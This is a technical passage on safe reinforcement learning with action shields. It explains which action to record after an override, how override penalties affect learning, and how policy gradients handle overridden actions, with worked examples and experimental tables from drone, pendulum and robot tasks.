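When a neural network replaces the table, the estimate for a blocked action drifts as the network learns about other states and actions, and no data on the blocked action ever correct it. The error is harder to predict than with a table, but it has the same source.

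### The modified-action MDP

A well-known theorem about recording executed actions seems at first sight to contradict this example. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what learning algorithms converge to when something changes the agent's actions before they take effect. Its model, the modified-action MDP, is an ordinary MDP plus a function $P_A(e \mid \pi, s)$ that gives the probability of executing action $e$ in state $s$ if the agent's policy is $\pi$. The paper calls $\pi$ the virtual policy and the resulting distribution of executed actions the empirical policy.

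A post-posed shield without memory fits the model easily. The probability of executing an action is the total probability of all proposals that lead to it:

$$P_A(e \mid \pi, s) = \sum_{a \,:\, a \text{ leads to } e} \pi(a \mid s).$$

With "retreat" as the fallback in state B, the agent retreats with probability $\pi(\text{retreat}) + \pi(\text{leap})$ and never leaps. The model covers much more than shields, because the modification may depend on the whole policy, not only on the action proposed in the current state.

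Langlois and Everitt analyse three algorithms that all record the executed action. They differ in which action supplies the value of the next state.

| Algorithm | Next action in the target | What it converges to |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the highest-valued of all actions | the optimal values of the MDP without modification |
| Virtual SARSA | a fresh sample from the agent's own policy | the same |
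| Empirical SARSA | the action that is executed next | the values of the behaviour as executed, if a stable solution exists |

Their theorem for Q-learning says that the estimates converge with probability 1 to $Q^*$ of the original, unmodified MDP, provided that every state-action pair runs infinitely often. The reason is visible in the equation that the limit has to satisfy:

$$Q(s,e) = r(s,e) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

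The function $P_A$ does not appear in the update's target, so modifying the actions changes how often each entry is updated but not the value it converges to. In the two-state example, the limit is 20 for "leap" and 18 for "enter", the same as without a shield.

Virtual SARSA reaches the same values if exploration also fades out so that the policy becomes greedy. Leike and colleagues (2017) had observed that Q-learning ignored modifications to its actions while SARSA adapted to them, and suggested that the cause was the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. But virtual SARSA is on-policy and ignores them too, so the deciding factor is the next action used in the target.

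Empirical SARSA accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one. Suppose the estimate for "leap" is 20 and the fallback is "retreat". The agent still proposes "leap" in state B, but the shield executes "retreat", so the target for "enter" is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. In state A, the agent therefore takes the long way round and earns 6, which is more than the 1.8 it earns with Q-learning but less than the 7.2 available.

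Empirical SARSA may also fail to converge. Langlois and Everitt construct an example with one state, three actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 1 is always worth 2 and action 2 is always worth −2. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state, but if the policy chooses it with probability 1, action 2 runs in its place. While the agent prefers action 1, action 3 is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$, so the agent should switch to action 3. Once it chooses action 3 with probability 1, that action is worth only $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$, so the agent should switch back. Mixing actions 1 and 3 doesn't help, because action 3 is worth more than 2 whenever its probability is below 1.

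### Why a strict shield falls outside the theorem

The theorem's condition applies to executed actions, not proposed ones. A strict shield makes $P_A(\text{leap} \mid \pi, B)$ zero for every policy $\pi$, so the agent never executes leap in $B$, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the value of that pair. This is why the estimate in the worked example could stay at its starting value.

The standard remedy for unvisited state-action pairs is random exploration. In ε-greedy exploration, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-valued one otherwise. With ε at 0.1 and three actions, the agent proposes "leap" on at least one visit in 30. But the shield acts after the agent proposes an action, so more exploration produces more overrides and the agent still never leaps. Langlois and Everitt point out that in a modified-action MDP, neither ε-greedy exploration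 nor any other general rule for the policy guarantees that the agent visits every pair.

The only way to meet the condition would be for the shield to allow "leap" occasionally throughout training. The agent would then have to break the safety rule infinitely often to learn the value of "leap". This would not help an agent that keeps its shield, because the correct unshielded values are the 20 and 18 that led it to earn 1.8.

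The theorem grew out of work on interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's policy with a fixed alternative. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proved that Q-learning ignores such interruptions, that ordinary SARSA does not, and that a modified version, "Safe Sarsa", does. Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result to modifications that depend on the policy in arbitrary ways. Occasional interruptions still let every action run at other times, so the theorem's condition on visits is realistic. If the interruptions will end after training, the designer also wants the agent to ignore them, because a policy that adapted to them might rely on them. But an agent with a permanent shield will always act through it, so values that ignore the shield are the wrong ones to act on.

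### Restricting the maximum to safe actions

A small change makes it sound to record executed actions. The target should consider only the actions that the shield would permit in the next state:

$$Q(s,e) \leftarrow Q(s,e) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_{\text{safe}}(s')} Q(s',a') - Q(s,e)\,\big].$$

The starting value of "leap" no longer enters any calculation. "Cross" converges to 8 and "retreat" to 2, so "enter" converges to $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$. These are the optimal values of the MDP without the blocked actions, and an agent behind a preemptive shield learns the same values. The convergence proof now requires infinitely many visits only to the permitted state-action pairs, which random exploration can provide.

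The restriction must also apply when the agent chooses an action. If the agent learned that "enter" is worth 7.2 but still picked from all three actions in state B, it would propose "leap", whose value of 20 was never updated. The shield would replace "leap" with "retreat", and the agent would earn 1.8 again. Krasowski and colleagues describe both restrictions for deep Q-learning with action masking. The agent picks the safe action with the highest estimated value, and the target takes its maximum over the safe actions in the next state.

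With a preemptive shield, the list of safe actions is already available. With a post-posed shield, the program has to test every action in $s'$ and store the result in the tuple. If the shield has memory, the list also depends on the shield's state, so the program should build it at the time of the step rather than reconstruct it later from $s'$ alone.

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, no program can list every safe one. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a counterpart for that case that uses soft actor-critic, in which one network (the actor) proposes actions and another (the critic) estimates their values. The replay buffer, the store of past tuples that the networks learn from, keeps both the proposed and the executed action, and the critic trains on the executed one. To compute the target, the algorithm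 samples a next action from the actor, passes it through the safety filter, and uses the critic's value for the filtered action, so the target never includes the value of an action that the filter would block.

This differs slightly from a restricted maximum because the critic learns what the current actor earns behind the filter, much as in empirical SARSA. If the actor proposes "leap" and the filter returns "retreat", the target for "enter" is 1.8, not 7.2. The estimate rises only as the actor improves.

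### Recording both actions

An override can also update two entries. Alshiekh and colleagues always update the executed action with the reward it earned. They then update the proposed action as well, either with a negative reward or with the same reward that the executed action received. The version with the same reward is

$$Q(s,x) \leftarrow Q(s,x) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,x)\,\big] \qquad \text{for } x = a \text{ and } x = e.$$

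Recording both actions converges to the same values as recording the proposed action alone. The entry for "retreat" receives the same kind of target whether the agent proposed retreating or the shield substituted it, so the additional updates introduce no bias. The entry for "leap" can't freeze, because every proposal moves it towards 2. The method needs no list of safe actions, and it makes better use of the data. For the robot with seven actions that lead to braking, every override would improve the estimate for braking itself. If the fallback is the best safe action, a blocked action ties with it, as it does when only proposed actions are recorded.

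If the agent submits a ranking of several actions, one step can update even more entries. Alshiekh and colleagues tested this with table-based Q-learning in a 15-by-9 grid world, where a robot had to visit two coloured regions in order while an opponent circled the centre. An unsafe choice led to at least two updates when the agent submitted a single action, and up to four when it submitted a ranking of three. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the optimal path, while the others settled on longer routes.

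The additional updates are one possible reason, but the ranking also changed what the shield executed. After an override, an agent that submits one action gets an arbitrary fallback, while an agent that submits three often gets its own second choice. The experiment can't separate the two effects. The convergence argument implies that the unpenalised agents should all find the optimal path eventually, and the experiment doesn't contradict this because training stopped after a finite number of episodes.

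### The safety-aware update in RECREG

A shield that learns during training makes the problem harder. Early on, it may permit an unsafe action, and the agent learns to expect a high reward from it. That estimate stays high even after the shield learns to block the action. Goodall and Belardinelli designed the update in *RECREG* for this situation.

RECREG trains two policies. The task policy pursues reward, and the backup policy minimises the risk of breaking the rule and supplies the fallback actions. For the task policy, Goodall and Belardinelli define a safety-aware Bellman operator. A Bellman operator is a formula that takes a table of values and returns an improved one, and Q-learning approximates its repeated use from samples. Theirs is

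$$(B_{\text{safe}}Q)(s,a) = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big] & \text{if the shield permits } a \text{ in } s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ includes the state of the safety automaton. When the shield rejects a proposal, the algorithm first moves the estimate for the rejected action towards 0. It then executes a backup action and updates that action's estimate in the normal way. Both actions enter the table, but only the executed one receives the observed reward.

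Suppose "leap" got past the shield early in training and its estimate rose to 20. With a learning rate of 0.1, nine rejections bring the estimate down to 7.7, below the 8 for "cross", and the agent starts to cross. If only the executed action were stored, the estimate for "leap" would stay at 20 permanently.

The proof of convergence first shows that the operator is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two tables. For a blocked action, the operator returns 0 for both tables, so the results are identical. For a permitted action, the results differ by at most $\gamma$ times the largest difference between the tables, as in ordinary Q-learning. Applying the operator repeatedly therefore leads to a single fixed point. The proof then shows that this fixed point contains the optimal values under the shield's restrictions. Blocked actions are worth 0 and, if no reward is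 negative, permitted actions are worth at least 0, so the maximum over all actions always equals the maximum over the permitted ones. Breaking ties in favour of permitted actions ensures that the action chosen is also permitted. The operator therefore has the effect of a restricted maximum without needing the list of safe actions in the next state.

The assumption of non-negative rewards is essential. If crossing had a reward of −2 and retreating a reward of −8, a rejected "leap" valued at 0 would look like the best choice in state B. MediaStreaming, one of the environments in the RECREG experiments, produced average returns of about −21, and the proof does not cover negative rewards. An engineer with negative rewards can replace the 0 with a number below any possible return. If the rewards have a negative lower bound $r_{\min}$ and the discount factor is $\gamma$, any value below $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$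 works. For a worst reward of −8 and a discount factor of 0.9, this is any value below −80. Adding a constant to all rewards to make them positive is riskier, because it also makes longer episodes more attractive in tasks that end.

The proof also assumes that the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often, which matters when the shield learns from data. For the task policy, a rejected proposal counts as a visit because it triggers an update. The risk estimates behind the shield, however, change only when an action runs. If a few unlucky outcomes make a safe action look too dangerous, the shield blocks it, and no new data arrive to correct the mistake unless the backup policy happens to try the action. The theorem on modified actions has the same gap, but in the agent's estimates. The problem does not arise when the designer knows the transition probabilities and computes the shield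 from them.

Goodall and Belardinelli also consider a shield that keeps making mistakes, with a small probability $\delta$ at each check. They bound the resulting error in the values by a term of order $\delta R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The bound is loose. With a largest reward of 20, a discount factor of 0.9 and one mistake in 100 checks, it comes to 20, as large as the highest value in the example.

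### Which advice to follow

Recent papers differ on which action to store. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* trains its critic on the executed action. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that the agent learns in a safe environment protected by the filter, so the buffer should hold the proposed action. It requires the proposed action for on-policy algorithms, but also allows the executed action for off-policy ones, on the grounds that the filter can act as an expert. The comparison with an expert is a little misleading for Q-learning, which doesn't imitate the actions in its data. Recording "retreat" only teaches the agent that retreating earns 2.

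Goodall and Belardinelli object to treating the shield as part of the environment, as Recovery RL does. They argue that the agent can still get stuck on rewarding but unsafe proposals. The two-state example only partly supports them. If the estimate for "leap" has reached 20 and the fallback is "retreat", recording the proposed action brings the estimate below 8 after 11 overrides, while RECREG takes nine. If the fallback is "cross", the agent does get stuck on "leap", but it loses no reward while the shield is on. Their objection is therefore strongest where the overrides themselves are a problem, or where the shield may later change or be removed. The experiments comparing RECREG with Recovery RL can't settle the matter, because the two methods also measure risk differently.

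The broadest experiment on learning tuples had mixed results. Krasowski and colleagues trained agents to stabilise a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, using five algorithms with ten random seeds each. Recording the executed action instead of the proposed one lowered performance when the shield replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, but improved it when the shield projected them to the closest safe ones. The tuple with a penalty did best in both cases. These results are weak evidence about what a user of Q-learning should store, because they are averages over all five algorithms. Only one of the five, deep Q-learning, is close to the algorithms discussed here, and two were versions of proximal policy optimization, which is on-policy.

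The theory is a better guide for value-based methods. Recording the proposed action is the simplest correct choice for a shield that stays fixed and active. It needs no changes to the algorithm and no list of safe actions, and the learned values converge to those the agent will experience. Updating the entries for both the proposed and executed actions with the observed reward leads to the same values and lets the agent learn more from each override.

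Recording the executed action with a restricted maximum is better if the shield may change. A tuple recording that retreating from B earned 2 stays true under any shield, but one recording that proposing to cross earned 2 is true only for the shield that was running at the time. When an engineer loosens a cautious shield that blocked "cross", an agent that recorded its proposals has to unlearn a low value for crossing. An agent that recorded its executed actions would have credited all the early rewards to "retreat" and left the entry for "cross" empty. If its learning rate averages all rewards so far, the first successful crossing sets that entry to 8.

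An engineer who is unsure can store the proposed action, the executed action and the list of safe actions in the next state, and choose between the updates later. The combination to avoid is updating the executed action with a maximum taken over all next actions, including unsafe ones. It is easy to do this by accident by running standard Q-learning on a log of what the robot did. If the value estimates are stored in a table, an engineer can easily check for the symptom, which is a blocked action whose estimate has not changed since training began and is higher than that of every permitted action in the same state.

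## Set a penalty for overridden actions

If the shield replaces "leap" with "cross", an agent that records its proposals may go on proposing "leap" indefinitely, because both actions earn 8 and the reward doesn't reflect the override. An override penalty subtracts an amount $p$ from the reward at each override. "Leap" is then worth $8-p$ while "cross" is still worth 8, so any positive penalty makes "cross" the better choice.

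The agent switches to "cross" sooner when the penalty is larger. With the same starting estimates as before (20 for "leap" and 8 for "cross") and a learning rate of 0.1, it switches after 46 overrides if the penalty is 0.1, after 25 if it is 1, and after 14 if it is 4.

If the shield stays on, the tie doesn't reduce the agent's reward, and the agent may not need a penalty. There is more reason to add one when the overrides themselves cause problems. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot's failsafe may brake abruptly or steer hard, which is uncomfortable for people nearby and strains the hardware, and that a robot needs time to recover from a full stop.

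The penalty has to apply to the proposed action. If the program stores the executed action and subtracts the penalty from that tuple's reward, the agent learns that "cross" is worth less than 8, although crossing was the right action.

### Constant, proportional and state-based penalties

A constant penalty charges the same amount for every override. It suits discrete actions, where "leap" is no nearer to "cross" than to "retreat".

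With continuous actions, the program can charge for the size of the correction. A common choice is the squared distance between the proposed action $a$ and the executed action $e$,

$$\text{penalty} = w\,\lVert a - e\rVert^2,$$

where the designer chooses the weight $w$. Suppose a shield limits a steering angle to 10 degrees and replaces anything larger with 10. Proposals of 11 and 15 degrees lead to the same executed action and the same reward, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call action aliasing. A constant penalty makes both proposals worse than 10 degrees by the same amount, so an agent that follows the slope of its value estimates still has no slope to follow between 15 and 11. The squared penalty charges $25w$ for one and $w$ for the other, and the slope leads back towards the limit.

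The penalty weight depends on the units of the action. Squared distances between angles are about 3,300 times smaller in radians than in degrees, so a weight that worked in degrees will have almost no effect in radians. Weights from different papers are therefore comparable only if the actions are on the same scale.

A squared penalty also has no upper limit, so a single extreme proposal can outweigh the task reward. A baseline in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) uses a bounded form, $w\,[1-\exp(-\lVert a-e\rVert^2/\sigma^2)]$, with $\sigma$ set to a quarter of the largest input. The penalty is $0.63w$ for a correction of size $\sigma$ and $0.98w$ for one of $2\sigma$. Beyond that it barely increases, so it again gives the agent little information about which way to change a proposal far outside the limits.

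The third kind penalises blocked actions whether or not the agent proposed them. A preemptive shield produces no overrides to penalise, and Krasowski and colleagues note that a penalty used with action masking reflects either how much the mask reduces the action space or a safety term in the reward function. If the program subtracts $c$ for each blocked action in the current state, the value of every action in state B falls by the same amount, $c$. This doesn't help the agent choose between actions in B, but it does make B less attractive.

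A variant leaves the reward unchanged. Each time the agent visits a state, this variant moves the value estimates of all the actions blocked there towards a low value. The RECREG update does the same, but only for the proposed action that was rejected.

### When the best policy stays the same

With a constant penalty, the agent maximises

$$J_p(\pi) = J(\pi) - p\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t I_t\Big],$$

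where $J(\pi)$ is the ordinary expected return behind the shield and $I_t$ is 1 at an override and 0 otherwise. For a proportional penalty, the squared correction takes the place of $I_t$ and $w$ takes the place of $p$.

The penalty changes the objective but not the best achievable return, however large the penalty is. If a policy triggers overrides, we can replace each blocked proposal with the action that the shield would have executed. The new policy behaves identically and earns the same reward, but it incurs no penalty because the shield lets safe proposals through. The penalty therefore only removes some policies from the set of optimal ones, such as the one that proposes "enter" and then "leap" behind a shield that substitutes "cross". *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) contains a similar proof for penalties combined with ending the episode.

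The argument assumes that the agent is able to propose the safe action every time, which may not be true for several reasons:

- The agent may still be exploring, so that some of its proposals are random.
- Its policy may be inherently random. If it draws steering angles from a bell curve centred on the limit, the shield overrides half of them, and the agent can only reduce the penalty by steering less than it should.
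- It may not see the shield's memory. In the water tank with a hidden timer, the agent can't tell whether "close" will go through, so a large penalty discourages it from moving the valve even when it is free to do so.

State-based penalties change the optimal policy even for an agent with none of these problems, because a policy that never proposes a blocked action still incurs them. In the two-state example, entering and then crossing is worth $0.9 \times (8-c)$, which is less than the 6 for the long way round once $c$ exceeds 1.33. A designer may want this if states with many blocked actions should be avoided, but the penalty then adds a new preference to the task, and the agent will give up reward to satisfy it.

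### How a penalty makes an agent too cautious

The effect of exploration is easy to calculate when "retreat" is the fallback. Suppose a SARSA agent stores its proposed actions and picks at random 10 per cent of the time. In state B it proposes "cross" with probability $0.9 + 0.1/3$, and "retreat" and "leap" with probability $0.1/3$ each. "Leap" is worth $2-p$, so the value of "enter" is

$$0.9\,\Big[\tfrac{28}{30}\times 8 + \tfrac{1}{30}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{30}\,(2-p)\Big] = 6.84 - 0.03\,p.$$

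The long way round is worth 6, so a penalty above 28 makes the agent avoid B altogether, even though it has learned that crossing is the best action there. The agent proposes "leap" by accident on one visit in 30, and the resulting penalties lower the value it learns for B. With "cross" as the fallback, each accident loses less reward and the threshold rises to 34.

Q-learning doesn't have this problem. Its target uses the highest value in B, which is 8 for any penalty, so "enter" is still worth 7.2. The agent receives penalties when it explores during training, but they don't change its estimate for "enter".

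For an exploration rate $\varepsilon$, the SARSA threshold is $4/\varepsilon - 12$, which is 8 at 20 per cent exploration and 388 at 1 per cent. A penalty of 30 that makes the agent avoid B at the start of training will therefore stop being too large as exploration decreases. But by then the agent enters B only through random exploration, in one episode out of 200 at 1 per cent, so it may take a very long time to learn that B has become worthwhile.

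At the gorge, the agent can propose a blocked action only once per episode. On a path that runs beside a cliff for ten steps, it can do so ten times, so the expected penalty is roughly ten times as high. Over-caution is therefore most likely where the best route stays close to the safety limit for many steps.

### The drone experiments

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig tested every combination of an override penalty and two other changes to training. The first change runs the filter during training, so that only safe actions reach the drone. The second is the penalty, which equals a weight $\alpha$ times the squared correction. The third is a safe reset, which draws a new starting state whenever the filter finds no safe way to continue from the original one. When the penalty is used on its own, the unsafe action runs, but the agent is still penalized for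 the correction the filter would have made.

A simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The permitted region was 5 per cent smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would have taken the drone outside it. The filter used a model of the drone to look for a safe sequence of inputs, 20 steps long in the simulation, and changed the agent's proposed action as little as possible. The researchers trained the agent with proximal policy optimization, using five random seeds per configuration. The agent could earn a reward of at most 1 on each of the 250 steps, and the researchers left all penalties out of the returns they reported.

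All three changes combined gave the highest return, the fastest convergence and the fewest violations in training. Safe resets sped up convergence considerably, and filtering removed nearly all violations. Runs that combined filtering with safe resets passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than standard training. But with all three changes, each step took five times as long to compute, so needing fewer steps helps mainly where steps are hard to collect, as on a physical drone.

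The researchers then varied the penalty with all three changes in place. They compared the resulting agents with agents trained without a filter, some of which received a constant penalty for actual violations.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Input rate of change | Training steps with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
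| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The few remaining violations occurred because the filter's limits were slightly soft. With the filter on, varying the weight between 0.1 and 10 hardly changed the return. The three results in that range differ by less than 4 points, while the standard deviation across seeds and starting states was about 14. The weight had a much clearer effect on how smoothly the drone flew.

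The study measures how fast the inputs change but does not count corrections. Fast changes are a sign of chattering, where the controller repeatedly pushes against a limit and the filter pushes back. The rate of change fell by two thirds between the smallest and largest weights. Either fewer or smaller corrections could explain this drop.

Agents trained with the two smaller weights relied almost entirely on the filter. Without it, the return at $\alpha = 1$ dropped from 214 to 31, while the return at $\alpha = 10$ did not drop. Every agent still broke the limits without the filter, but those trained with higher weights did so less often.

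For the hardware test, the team trained new agents in a more detailed simulation and flew each type five times on a real Crazyflie. The task was to fly a flat figure of eight twice in 15 seconds, with a maximum return of 375.

| Training | Return | Input rate of change | Training steps with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
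| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

Bejarano and colleagues emphasise the 20 per cent gain over the agent with no penalty. But compared with the agent trained with the violation penalty, the best filtered agent earned only about 1 per cent more and flew less smoothly, and the smoothest filtered agent earned 2 per cent less. The filtered agents' advantage was that they committed fewer violations during training. That is a strong reason to use the method when training on a real machine, but a weaker one if a simulator is available.

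### Studies that vary the size of the penalty

Markgraf and colleagues ran the widest comparison of penalty weights. They tested a squared penalty with four weights on four tasks, and trained seven agents for each setting. They used TD3, an off-policy algorithm that learns a single action for each state, and A2C, an on-policy algorithm that learns a probability distribution over actions. The table shows the average return in tests with the shield on, and the average number of overrides in brackets. Returns closer to zero are better.

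| Task and algorithm | No penalty | $w = 0.1$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 1$ | $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, TD3 | −11.5 (0.01) | −13.2 (0.03) | −29.3 (0) | −23.3 (0.07) | −45.5 (0) |
| Pendulum, A2C | −177.1 (170) | −32.9 (1.0) | −24.6 (0.5) | −114.2 (51) | −156.4 (39) |
| Quadrotor, TD3 | −49.4 (194) | −49.8 (170) | −43.8 (64) | −43.3 (66) | −42.8 (46) |
| Quadrotor, A2C | −66.1 (200) | −50.5 (162) | −52.8 (98) | −50.3 (64) | −51.5 (80) |
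| Building energy, TD3 | −16.1 (17) | −18.7 (3.1) | −20.0 (0.4) | −23.1 (0) | −20.9 (0) |
| Building energy, A2C | −14.1 (17) | −14.1 (13) | −13.9 (7.3) | −13.7 (4.7) | −13.4 (2.2) |
| Navigation, TD3 | −34.2 (84) | −34.2 (86) | −32.7 (80) | −39.1 (94) | −48.1 (97) |
| Navigation, A2C | −19.5 (57) | −22.0 (66) | −41.3 (97) | −50.2 (100) | −56.1 (100) |

Results vary widely between runs, so the small differences mean little, but several of the large ones are informative. On the pendulum task, TD3 almost never triggered the shield, so a penalty could only do harm. A2C triggered it constantly on the same task, and a penalty weight of 0.1 or 0.5 greatly improved its performance. The right weight therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the task, so a value copied from another project is only a starting point.

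An override rate of zero is not evidence of a good policy. In the building task, where the agent runs a battery and a heat pump, TD3 reached zero overrides at a penalty weight of 1, but its return fell.

The navigation results are the oddest, because heavier penalties led to more overrides. In this task an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, so the best route runs close to the blocked region. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of balancing safety and performance in this task. The squared penalty may also contribute. It is almost zero for a tiny correction, so an agent can trigger one at every step and lose little reward.

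The usable range for a constant penalty can be narrow. Thumm and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach the correct one of several buttons among moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 per failsafe intervention did not change how often the agent triggered the shield. At 0.1, the agent put avoiding the shield ahead of everything else, and its performance collapsed.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) reports 880 training runs with and without a constant penalty for interventions by the shield, which is called "run time assurance" in aerospace. The results show that a penalty of the same size can help or hurt. Agents learned to dock a spacecraft using proximal policy optimization, and the penalty was 0.001 per intervention. With one type of shield, left on during testing, the penalty raised the success rate from 50 to 89 per cent in three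 dimensions but lowered it from 92 to 73 per cent in two. The paper leaves the size of the penalty to future work.

The baseline with the bounded penalty in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* may have learned to be too cautious. The researchers tried weights of 0.3, 1 and 3 with a single seed and found the fewest collisions at 3. With three robots and four obstacles, the trained robots then reached at most 13 per cent of their goals, even with the filter still on. A robot that hardly moves also has few collisions, so collisions alone are a poor way to choose a weight. But the weight also multiplied a second safety term, so the penalty may not be the only cause of the low success rate.

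### Choosing the size

A designer can also let the program set the penalty. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses a limit on overrides, and the program raises the penalty while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. Thumm and colleagues tried a refined version, PID-Lagrangian, on a task where a robot arm works beside a person. Even after exhaustive tuning, it failed to find a policy that both performed well and triggered few interventions. They had more success without any penalty, by checking each whole action in advance and replacing it if it might trigger the failsafe later. This reduced interventions from 2.5 per cent of steps to about 0.25 per cent, with little or no loss of performance.

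For a fixed penalty, the calculations and experiments suggest the following procedure:

1. Train without a penalty, and record the return and the override rate with the shield on. If overrides are rare or harmless, stop here.
2. Scale continuous actions to a common range, such as −1 to 1, and use a proportional penalty. For discrete actions, use a constant one.
3. Estimate an upper limit. Multiply the penalty by the number of accidental overrides that exploration will cause on the best route, and keep the result well below what that route gains over the next best. For the SARSA agent at 10 per cent exploration, this gives a penalty well below 28.
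4. Start far below the limit and increase the penalty about threefold at a time, with several seeds for each value. A tenfold step can jump over the whole usable range, as it did in the button task.
5. Compare the returns without the penalty term, and choose the smallest penalty that brings the overrides down to an acceptable level without lowering the return.

If the override rate doesn't change, the penalty is probably too small. If both the override rate and the return fall, the agent is probably avoiding whole regions. The override rate alone isn't enough to detect this. In the two-state example, a SARSA agent with a penalty of 30 has almost no overrides but earns 6 when it could earn 7.2. The training log should also include the number of visits to states where the shield blocks an action. An agent that has learned to cross still visits B but proposes "leap" less often there, while an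 over-cautious agent stops visiting B. If the agent is over-cautious, reducing exploration may fix the problem without reducing the penalty, provided the agent still enters B often enough to correct its estimates.

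## Use policy gradients when discrete actions are overridden

Policy-gradient methods are more sensitive to overrides than Q-learning, which can use data from any source. Updates in REINFORCE, actor-critic methods and proximal policy optimization (PPO) depend on the agent's probability of sampling the action. After an override, the policy's probability for the executed action is the wrong one to use in the update, because the shield may execute that action much more often than the policy proposes it. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expect on-policy algorithms to learn better from the proposed action.

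For discrete actions, a policy network usually outputs one number per action, the logit $z_a$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

The score of action $a$ is the gradient of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ with respect to the logits. Its entry for the logit of $a$ is $1-\pi(a \mid s)$, and its entry for the logit of any other action $b$ is $-\pi(b \mid s)$. If the agent in state B proposes "cross", "retreat" and "leap" with equal probability, the score of "cross" is (0.67, −0.33, −0.33), with entries in the order the actions are listed.

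Scores average to zero when the actions come from $\pi$. Subtracting a constant, the baseline, from the return therefore doesn't change the expected gradient, as *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) notes. A good baseline makes the gradient estimates less noisy. Actor-critic methods use the critic's estimate of the state's value as the baseline. The return minus the baseline is the advantage, which is positive if the action did better than expected.

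### Two correct gradients for a post-posed shield

Suppose the shield substitutes "retreat" for "leap". Proposing "cross" earns 8 and proposing either of the others earns 2, so the expected reward in state B is

$$J = 8\,\pi(\text{cross}) + 2\,\pi(\text{retreat}) + 2\,\pi(\text{leap}),$$

which is 4 at equal probabilities. The shield's rule does not depend on the policy's parameters, so only the three probabilities change during an update. With $R(a)$ for the reward that follows proposal $a$,

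$$\nabla J = \sum_a R(a)\,\nabla \pi(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\,R(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\,\big].$$

This is the ordinary REINFORCE formula using the proposed action. In the example, it gives (1.33, −0.67, −0.67), so the agent learns to propose "cross" more often and the other two less often. In a longer task, the return from that step onwards replaces $R(a)$.

The same gradient follows from the executed actions, provided the program uses the probability that they run. That probability is the sum over all proposals leading to the same executed action $e$:

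$$P(e \mid s) = \sum_{a \,:\, a \text{ leads to } e} \pi(a \mid s), \qquad \nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim P}\big[\,R(e)\,\nabla \log P(e \mid s)\,\big].$$

"Retreat" runs with probability 2/3. The gradient of $\log P(e \mid s)$ is the average score of the proposals that lead to $e$, weighted by their probabilities. For "retreat", this gradient is (−0.33, 0.17, 0.17). Combining it with the score of "cross" gives $\tfrac13 \times 8 \times (0.67, -0.33, -0.33) + \tfrac23 \times 2 \times (-0.33, 0.17, 0.17)$, which is again (1.33, −0.67, −0.67).

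The summed version is less noisy because it averages over proposals that lead to the same executed action. With a baseline of 4, the variance of the estimates for "retreat" and "leap" falls from 0.89 to 0.22. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (2018) proves the corresponding result for continuous actions that a program clips to a permitted range, and *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) derives a lower-variance estimator of this kind for other transformations. However, the summed version requires the program to run the shield on every possible proposal to find which ones lead to the executed action, whereas scoring the proposed action does not.

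### Why the executed action's own probability is wrong

The common mistake is to store the executed action and score it with $\nabla \log \pi(e \mid s)$, as if the agent had chosen it. As with Q-learning, training on a log of executed actions is an easy way to make it. In state B, the resulting estimate depends on the baseline:

| Estimate in state B | cross | retreat | leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient, any baseline | 1.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
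| Executed action, no baseline | 1.33 | 0 | −1.33 |
| Executed action, baseline 4 | 1.33 | −1.33 | 0 |
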